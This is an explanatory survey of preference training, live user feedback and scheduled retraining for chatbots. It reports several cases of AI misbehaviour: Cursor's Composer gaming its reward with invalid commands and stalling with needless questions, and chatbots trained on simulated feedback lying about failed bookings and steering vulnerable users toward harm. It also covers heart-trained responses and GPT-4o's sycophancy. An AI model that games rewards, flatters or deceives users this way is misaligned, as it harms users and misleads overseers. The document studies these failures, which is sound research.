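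The update served these people worse than the model it replaced, judged by what they wanted at the time. But their preference may have been a product of GPT-4o's influence. Critics had called one version of the model sycophantic, and people who talk to a flattering chatbot every day may come to want flattery. If so, a developer who gave these users what they asked for would have risked the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. Other users may just have liked a warmer style, or had months of work that depended on how one model behaved. We can't tell from the protest alone how many users belonged to each group.

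It also doesn't show that GPT-5's reward model was at fault. OpenAI had replaced the entire model, and any part of the new model's training could have made it seem colder. Even a perfectly current reward model would leave users with minority preferences dissatisfied when τ is low. Settings for warmth and tone address this in a way that retraining on pooled comparisons cannot.

OpenAI handled later launches differently, telling users that the arrival of GPT-6 did not retire the older models they could select. But users protested again in November 2026, when the company announced with a month's notice that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT. TechRadar quotes one user who planned to cancel a subscription and another who called GPT-5.6 "the last great writing model". Social media comments can't show how common these views are, but they do show that some people experience replacement itself as a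 loss.

### What a round costs and whose judgement it records

If each of the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 took two minutes, they required about 47,000 hours of work, or some 24 people working full time for a year. The annotators also had to write the prompts. Hiring more annotators does not guarantee usable data. Meta found that example answers collected from different vendors for supervised fine-tuning led to markedly different models.

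Retraining takes more than new labels. For each version of its social chatbot, Meta filtered and sampled users' conversations, had annotators judge responses, and trained reward models with up to 70 billion parameters. It then trained the chatbot with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and checked the result before running a week-long test, typically with 10% of traffic in each of two groups. Having three annotators judge every pair would triple the labelling, but reward models trained on one verdict per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous verdicts. Agreement between annotators mattered more for testing, because single verdicts were too noisy to show whether training had helped.

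Replacing a model also makes work for customers. OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a widely available model from the API, and it advises developers to compare the old and new models on the same requests before they switch. Developers repeat this work for each product built on the model every time it is replaced. A company that retrained its models more often to keep up with preferences would create more of this work for its customers.

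Despite this expense, the new judgements come mainly from people working for the company. Llama 2's annotators applied Meta's guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and Meta says its supervised fine-tuning data contained no user data. The social chatbot's developers did use conversations from current users, balanced by region, language and purpose so that no popular character dominated, but trained annotators still decided which response was better. The reward model would therefore reflect a change in what users talk about within a round or two, but it would reflect a change in what they like only if the annotators shared that change or the developers noticed it and revised the guidelines.

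When developers notice a mismatch, retraining can correct it. Meta's chatbot often answered Hindi messages in English, and the reward model favoured those English responses. The developers collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and built new training examples from the failures. On a set of difficult cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The original comparisons had represented Hindi speakers badly, and the users' wishes probably hadn't changed. The failures were also easy to recognise, unlike a gradual change in taste.

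Meta also tried to learn directly from its chatbot's users, by training models to predict when someone would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. These signals broadly agreed with the annotators' preferences. But people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a policy could earn approval by flattering users. Nie and colleagues judged the signals unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

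## Live user feedback: experiments and deployments

Nie and colleagues kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning, but other developers train on those reactions directly, and some release an updated model every few hours. The faults of such a model can't be due to old ratings, so these systems are a good test of the claim that live feedback keeps a model in line with what people want.

### The argument for never freezing a model

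In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that reinforcement learning should continue for as long as a system is in use. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has fallen too far. Performance therefore falls between retrainings and rises after each one. A system that kept learning from its own results would not depend on someone noticing the decline.

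The argument applies only to systems that still receive a reward signal after release and whose environment is too complex for them to find a perfect policy. It doesn't apply to a checkers engine, because researchers have solved checkers and more learning can't improve the engine's play. In most real settings, however, a system can't find the best policy, so if it settles on a single one, it misses improvements it could have made using the reward signal.

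Behdin and colleagues' strongest commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to passengers with an algorithm that updates itself from the results. The algorithm increased revenue by more than $30 million a year and shortened passengers' waits.

They list four kinds of change that a deployed system faces: outside conditions shift, the people in charge revise its goals, new situations arise, and the system's actions change its surroundings. Their example of the last is a recommendation system that changes users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting the same content. They count this as one more reason for the system to keep learning. But if the system caused the change, learning from the new preferences reinforces its influence.

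Behdin and colleagues concede that scheduled retraining is also a form of adaptation. Their main objection is that people have to decide when and how to do it. They also address the objection that developers can test a fixed policy more thoroughly. They reply that a fixed policy becomes less safe as conditions change, and they advise developers to monitor a learning system continuously and keep a fallback policy ready.

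Their most important reply here is about unreliable rewards, where they limit their claim to signals that "can be trusted". Their examples of reliable feedback include revenue, click-through rates and how often users accept suggestions. A completed taxi ride is good evidence that the passenger got what they wanted, but a click shows only that somebody opened something, and a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer may show only that the answer was pleasant to read.

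### Updating a coding model every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has gone further than most in training on live reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned these reactions into a reward. Suppose they want a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

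0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so each update makes the earlier data less useful. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

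Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. In a randomised comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Neither of Cursor's reports compares frequent updates with equally extensive training on older reactions, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from using recent ones.

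Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, avoiding a negative reward. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer then began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not lower its reward. Edits would have become steadily rarer if the developers had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

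Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to sustain, because real users trying to get work done will not tolerate them. They treat each exploit as a bug report. This is plausible for code, since programmers often find out quickly whether an edit works. Even so, the reward did not correct the excess of questions, and the developers had to be watching a separate number to catch it.

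### Simulated users who reward the wrong answer

In many conversations, the user can't run the answer to see if it works. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested live feedback in four such settings, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the current chatbot talked to the simulated users, who in effect gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings and doesn't need pairs of responses.

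| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
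| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these tests every user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixed population in which most users gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while it treated everyone else properly. These vulnerable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the descriptions left this out.

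The formula for the best policy under RLHF suggests why such a small minority is enough. It applies to each prompt separately and doesn't include the share of vulnerable users. If a prompt reveals that the user will reward encouragement, encouragement is the best response, whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. A smaller share leaves fewer examples to learn from, but it also makes the harm harder to detect, because a chatbot that misled every vulnerable user and nobody else would still behave well in 98% of conversations.

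Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing standard safety data into every round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tested versions of the veto that used a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked well everywhere.

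In the booking test, vetoes stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model was worse at recognising this as harmful. In the therapy and political tests, the veto model removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became consistently harmful, apparently by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

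Standard tests missed much of the problem. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the harm.

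The users in these experiments were simulated, partly for ethical reasons, and the researchers chose which behaviour the simulated users would reward. The results therefore don't show how often real people reward harmful answers, and the researchers say the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The experiments do show a weakness in live feedback that ordinary rating mostly lacks. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. With live feedback, a user's messages or a record of earlier conversations can reveal what will work on that person.

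### Training for hearts at Meta

Meta has tested live feedback from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can mark a response with a heart, called a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would receive a heart. They chose hearts over other signals partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

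The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to this reward model, alongside those for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

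| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts, but hearts are rare, so a 28% increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 responses. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from less than 1% to about 19%. That interval treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

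Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did so again after the next message. Both versions trained for hearts became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

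The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues measured it with a reward model trained on experts' judgements, but they used live feedback because experts' priorities may differ from users'. Users might prefer the new style. The problems with hearts are clearer. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. That model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

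Hearts are also weak evidence of what users in general want. Only about 0.1% of responses received one, and the current users who choose to give them may differ from those who never react. If older users give hearts more readily than younger ones, for example, the reward will reflect older users' tastes whatever the mix of people using the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows that a company's checks can miss problems caused by user feedback. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The release finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring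 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

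OpenAI had several chances to stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, a risk staff had discussed for some time. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

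The user trial was a poor check on the new reward. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts the same kind of ratings.

User feedback did help reveal the problem after release. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and other signals, including feedback, and thanked people for speaking up. So live feedback can help detect problems even when it is a bad training target. A person who complains that a chatbot has started flattering users is judging its behaviour over many answers, which a thumbs-up on one answer doesn't capture.

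OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and train for long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop using ratings as a reward.

### How flattery affects the people who rate it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether sycophantic answers change how people see their own behaviour. If so, training on users' ratings could distort those users' judgement as well as waste their time.

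They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged the author of each post to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the author's behaviour 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The paper's headline figure is that models endorse users 49% more often than humans do. This matches the average of the three results, so it appears to be in percentage points.

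In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. One group's chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other group's disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did. They were also half a point, or about 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

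The same people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Each person talked to only one chatbot, but a developer who compared the two groups' ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people considered imagined conflicts, and the effects on their judgement of themselves were larger. Participants trusted an answer less when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Making the style warmer or more neutral didn't change the effect either. One possible explanation for the effect is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

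The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The difference between the groups may therefore come partly from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise. In the real conflicts, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Either way, Cheng and colleagues found that the chatbot's answers in a single conversation changed what people thought of their own conduct. They measured intentions shortly afterwards, so we don't know how long the effect lasts or whether people acted on their intentions.

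### Why fresher ratings do not help

In these cases the ratings were recent, and most came from the people the system served. They were still misleading because they measured approval at the moment of rating, which a system can raise without serving people better.

Suppose, as a variation on the earlier example, that 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one when they first read them, but only 40% would prefer it a month later. With τ at 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both equally often, a policy trained on immediate ratings gives the flattering answer about 58 times as often as the frank one. A policy trained on the later ratings does the reverse. Retraining on immediate ratings has the same result whether it happens every five hours or every five months, because neither schedule includes the later ratings.

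Now suppose that months of flattery raise the immediate preference for it to 70%. The next update makes the flattering answer about 4,800 times as common as the frank one. The developer measures rising approval throughout, and more frequent updates only speed this up. In the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, faster updating helped because the assistants were pulling people back towards their earlier values. It can't help in the same way when a system pulls people towards whatever earns good ratings.

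### Delay, complaints and outside checks

One remedy is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) approximates this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this made the trained model more useful than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction remained high. The approach should work well for cases like the failed booking, where the user soon learns what happened. The researchers acknowledge that simple simulated outcomes may not capture longer chains of events. The effects of advice about a marriage or a career can take years to appear.

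Delayed feedback is also a problem for a system that depends on fresh data. If Cursor waited three weeks for a rating while releasing a new model every five hours, the rating would apply to a model about 100 versions old. This would bring back the policy shift that rapid updates are meant to prevent. Cursor still expects feedback to take longer as its models take on longer tasks, but thinks it will be clearer because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

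Feedback collected later isn't always better. Han and colleagues suggest training on retention (whether users come back) but warn that it is hard to predict from individual responses. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so rewarding retention could also favour flattery. Delayed ratings have a similar weakness if the system has changed the person in the meantime, as happened to Alice, the dieter in Carroll and colleagues' example.

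Another option is to learn from complaints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *DRIFT* that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, but many show dissatisfaction by correcting the chatbot or asking again. In a dataset of about 89,000 real conversations, GPT-4 labelled users as dissatisfied in 12% and satisfied in 5%. The method pairs each answer that disappointed a user with a new one, which the current model writes after seeing the complaint. The researchers then use DPO to train the model to prefer the new answer.

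This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that kept reusing answers users had liked lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. Wang and colleagues suspect that those fixed answers became stale as the model changed. Their method avoids this by writing new answers each time, but no user confirms that the new answers are better.

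Complaints are a good way to find answers that fail to do what the user asked. They do little to prevent sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it. They can also penalise honesty, as they did when the chatbot admitted a booking error.

Mitchell and colleagues propose treating the chatbot as an intervention, as in a medical trial, and tracking its effects on people over time with established questionnaires on matters such as loneliness, dependence and well-being. If researchers assign people to different chatbots at random, they can compare the groups and detect influence that satisfied users would not report. Companies already assign users at random when they test new models, so they could follow the same groups for longer and ask different questions.

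Some participants in such trials drop out, and those who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Researchers have also tried to estimate questionnaire scores from what people write, which would be much cheaper, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these estimates are only weak approximations. Using one as a reward could also teach a chatbot to get people to write as if they were well. It is probably safer to use these measures to decide whether to withdraw a model than to train on them.

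People outside the conversation can judge an answer that isn't aimed at them. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, Reddit users recognised faults that the models excused, and the researchers recommend that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. But outside judges need enough information. Someone who reads the chat without the record of what the tool returned can't tell that a booking failed. They may also miss a good reason for a user's request, or mistake a change of mind for a bad influence. Paying outside judges takes time and money, which live feedback was supposed to save.

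Developers can combine the two sources without giving them equal weight. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye is not rewarded if the user still needs help. Users' reactions would then help developers choose among good answers but would not make up for a bad one. This depends on sound helpfulness judgements and on the developer respecting them when they conflict with what users like. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its testers knew the document, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial.

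## Values stored outside the reward model

A chatbot picks up values from the text it first learned from and from the example answers it imitated in supervised fine-tuning, as well as from its reward model. Scheduled retraining and live user feedback both replace old judgements with newer ones, but they are meant to correct outdated values that come from the reward model. In the formula for the best policy, the reward model supplies only the scores, and the reference policy, π_ref, contains whatever the chatbot learned earlier.

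In the running example, π_ref produced responses A and B equally often. Suppose instead that it produces A nine times as often, and that support for A has fallen to 40%. A refitted reward model then favours B by 0.41. At τ = 0.1, this multiplies B's odds by about 58, making B roughly six times as likely as A. At τ = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5, so A is still six times as likely as B even though the reward model is up to date. If the new comparisons never contrast A with B, the reward model may score the two equally, in which case the old nine-to-one ratio remains at any τ.

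### What fine-tuning sets and preference training leaves alone

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training at which a model acquires its values. They measured values as the positions a model takes when asked, using 550 questions from the PRISM prompts on 11 disputed topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At regular points during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement.

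Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately on two datasets. WildChat is a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Alpaca is a set of instructions and answers that a language model generated. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that share by one point and the share of supportive answers by 15. The datasets lean the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive. The researchers think WildChat is so neutral because GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, wrote many of its answers. A newer model trained on those answers picks up the older model's caution without any reward model.

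The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and with SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference policy and largely stops updating the model once the preferred response leads by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed values little or not at all, but their UltraFeedback figures are less clear-cut. Depending on the algorithm, the neutral share fell by 5 to 13 points on abortion and by 10 to 24 points on climate change. A 24-point fall is not obviously small compared with the 38-point change that fine-tuning produced on immigration.

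One possible explanation for the limited movement is that the chosen and rejected responses in both datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write one response for and one against a position for each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the same side as preferred throughout. When the labels favoured support, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's share of supportive responses on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged.

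So preference training can change a model's positions if the comparisons contrast them, but not with every algorithm. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy when τ is the same, so their different results must come from the settings, from errors in PPO's reward model, or from training that stopped short of the optimum. Bhatia and colleagues point to PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and weakening it did allow more movement.

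Fresh comparisons are therefore not enough for a developer who retrains on a schedule. If both responses in each pair take the same side, raters cannot record that they have changed sides. And if the original fine-tuned model expresses the outdated position, following the advice to restart each round from that model brings the position back each time, even though this method worked best in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

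An informal 2026 update from interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind provides some evidence from much larger models. They applied supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the production models. The two groups behaved much alike on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers had not expected this and do not claim that it holds for other model families. The tests measured safety behaviour, which may not follow the same pattern as positions on immigration.

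The same team at Google DeepMind reports that editing the example answers instead, by removing those with an unwanted trait, often works surprisingly poorly. Fine-tuned Gemini models showed traits such as confusion about the date, and the team considered seven hypotheses for why filtering fails.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it has leanings of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations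 of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

To measure this, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, ability, freedom) or communion (love, family, friendship). Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training.

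They then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third model family. Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

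Large developers collect more comparisons than this (Meta had 1.4 million for Llama 2), so the inherited difference may be smaller in production. Single words are also a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues trained only small models. But the result makes it harder to infer preference changes from successive reward models. If a developer moves to a new base model between two rounds, the scores can shift from freedom towards love even if no rater has changed their mind. Keeping the same base model would avoid this, but would carry its leanings into each new round.

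Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries based on survey items to each of 106 language models. They scored the answers on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and stimulation, and compared them with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. The average distance between people was 0.53. The distance from the human average was 1.08 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.95 for GPT-4o, 1.03 for GPT-4.1 and 0.97 for GPT-5. The models' values therefore changed between releases, but these four stayed about twice as far from the human average as people are from each other.

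Zhang and colleagues also conclude that each generation's answers cluster more tightly than the last, with GPT-2 to GPT-5 as their clearest case. But in their table, the spread rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.150 for GPT-5. The human answers stop in 2022, so the study can't show whether newer models have followed more recent changes in opinion. It does show that a newer model's values are not automatically closer to the public's.

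### Rewriting the rules

If values come from several stages of training, a developer may prefer to write them down once and use that statement at each stage. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a long document that describes the character, values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is a crucial part of training, but that Claude's outputs may not always match it.

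In the central step, the model criticises and revises its own responses using the principles (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to create training data and rank responses.

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. It reads a relevant principle, criticises its answer and writes a better one.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers.
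4. A model compares pairs of new responses in the light of the principles, and its choices take the place of raters' choices in preference training.

To change the behaviour, the developers edit the text and repeat the steps, which requires computing time but no new raters. Unlike new comparisons alone, the third step also reaches the stage that set most of the positions in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

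OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a framework that people outside the company can examine and help shape. OpenAI invites public feedback and keeps the source in a public repository, along with prompts for testing whether models comply. Anyone can therefore compare one version with the next, which is rarely possible with the guidelines that companies give to raters.

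The revisions show what a company thinks has become outdated. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 the company clarified how its models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering. That removal need not reflect a change in anyone's preferences, since the guidance no longer fitted the newer models. Policy shift makes old comparisons less useful in a similar way.

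Editing a document doesn't change a model's behavior until developers train on the new version or put it in the model's instructions. They also have to give it enough weight, which OpenAI did not do before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Scoring responses against a rule

An ordinary reward model learns one standard from its comparisons and applies it to everything. A developer can instead train a reward model that takes the standard as an extra input, so that the score r(prompt, response) becomes r(prompt, response, rule). In training, the same pair of responses appears under different rules with different verdicts. If the pair is a long answer and a short one, the long answer wins under "explain every step" and the short one wins under "answer in one sentence", so the reward model must use the rule to predict the verdict.

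Suppose the majority comes to prefer short answers to long ones. The developer replaces the rule favoring long answers with one favoring short answers and scores the existing responses again. If the system uses best-of-n sampling, the new rule takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the developer still has to train the policy on the new scores.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic of this general kind, but it writes comments instead of giving a score. The critic, a 27-billion-parameter language model, reads a request, an answer and a card that describes the desired style, such as warm or concise. It then explains what to change and what to keep, or accepts the answer. The researchers train a separate small add-on to the chatbot for each style. A new card would change the critic's comments on the same answer without any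 new human comparisons.

The approach could also make some old data usable again. If developers had stored each batch of comparisons with the guidelines its raters followed, the reward model could learn that verdicts differed because the guidelines did.

A rule is still a poor way to discover what people want. A developer who knows that 60% of people now prefer B can easily use a rule to act on this, but someone has to measure that 60% first. A reward model may also misapply a rule unlike any in its training data, just as it misjudges unfamiliar responses. Developers need some new human judgements to check for this, though probably far fewer than they would need to fit a new reward model.

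### Remembering each user's preferences

If users want different things but all get the same answer, neither a new rule nor a new reward model can satisfy all of them. If 40% of users prefer A and 60% prefer B, giving everyone B satisfies 60%. An assistant that remembers each user's preference could satisfy everyone, and it does better than the single answer if it gives more than 60% of users the answer they prefer.

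Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks, which stores short notes about each user. The language model itself stays fixed. Their method, PAHF, has three steps:

1. Before acting, the agent looks for relevant notes. If someone asks for their favourite drink and it finds none, it asks which drink they mean and stores the answer.
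2. It acts on the request and the notes.
3. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"). The agent finds the closest existing note and rewrites it, or adds a new one if nothing is similar enough.

An agent can ask about a preference when it has no note of it, but it needs corrections to fix an outdated note, because nothing prompts it to ask. Liang and colleagues show that if a user's preferences change K times during T tasks, an agent that never learns from its mistakes can make a number of errors proportional to T, while one that learns from the first error after each change makes at most about K.

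They tested this on household tasks for 40 simulated users and shopping tasks for 20. Agents first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed correctly.

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
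|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory with both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household test, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than one with no memory. It kept relying on its old notes and rarely asked again. Agents that learned from corrections did about as well after the change as before, although the new preferences may have been easier to guess, since the agent without memory improved too. The shopping results are harder to explain, because every agent with memory did much better after the change, including the one that relied on questions. The agent without memory did not improve in the same way, so easier preferences probably don't explain the gains. The agents with memory may have gained more from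 a second round of learning than they lost by keeping old notes.

The simulated users also corrected mistakes far more reliably than real people would. If a user corrects each mistake with probability p, the agent makes 1/p mistakes on average before it receives a correction. Wang and colleagues give a range for explicit feedback that includes 2%, and at that rate the agent would make an average of 50 mistakes for each change of preference. Inferring the change from conversation would help, but the models tested on HorizonBench were bad at that.

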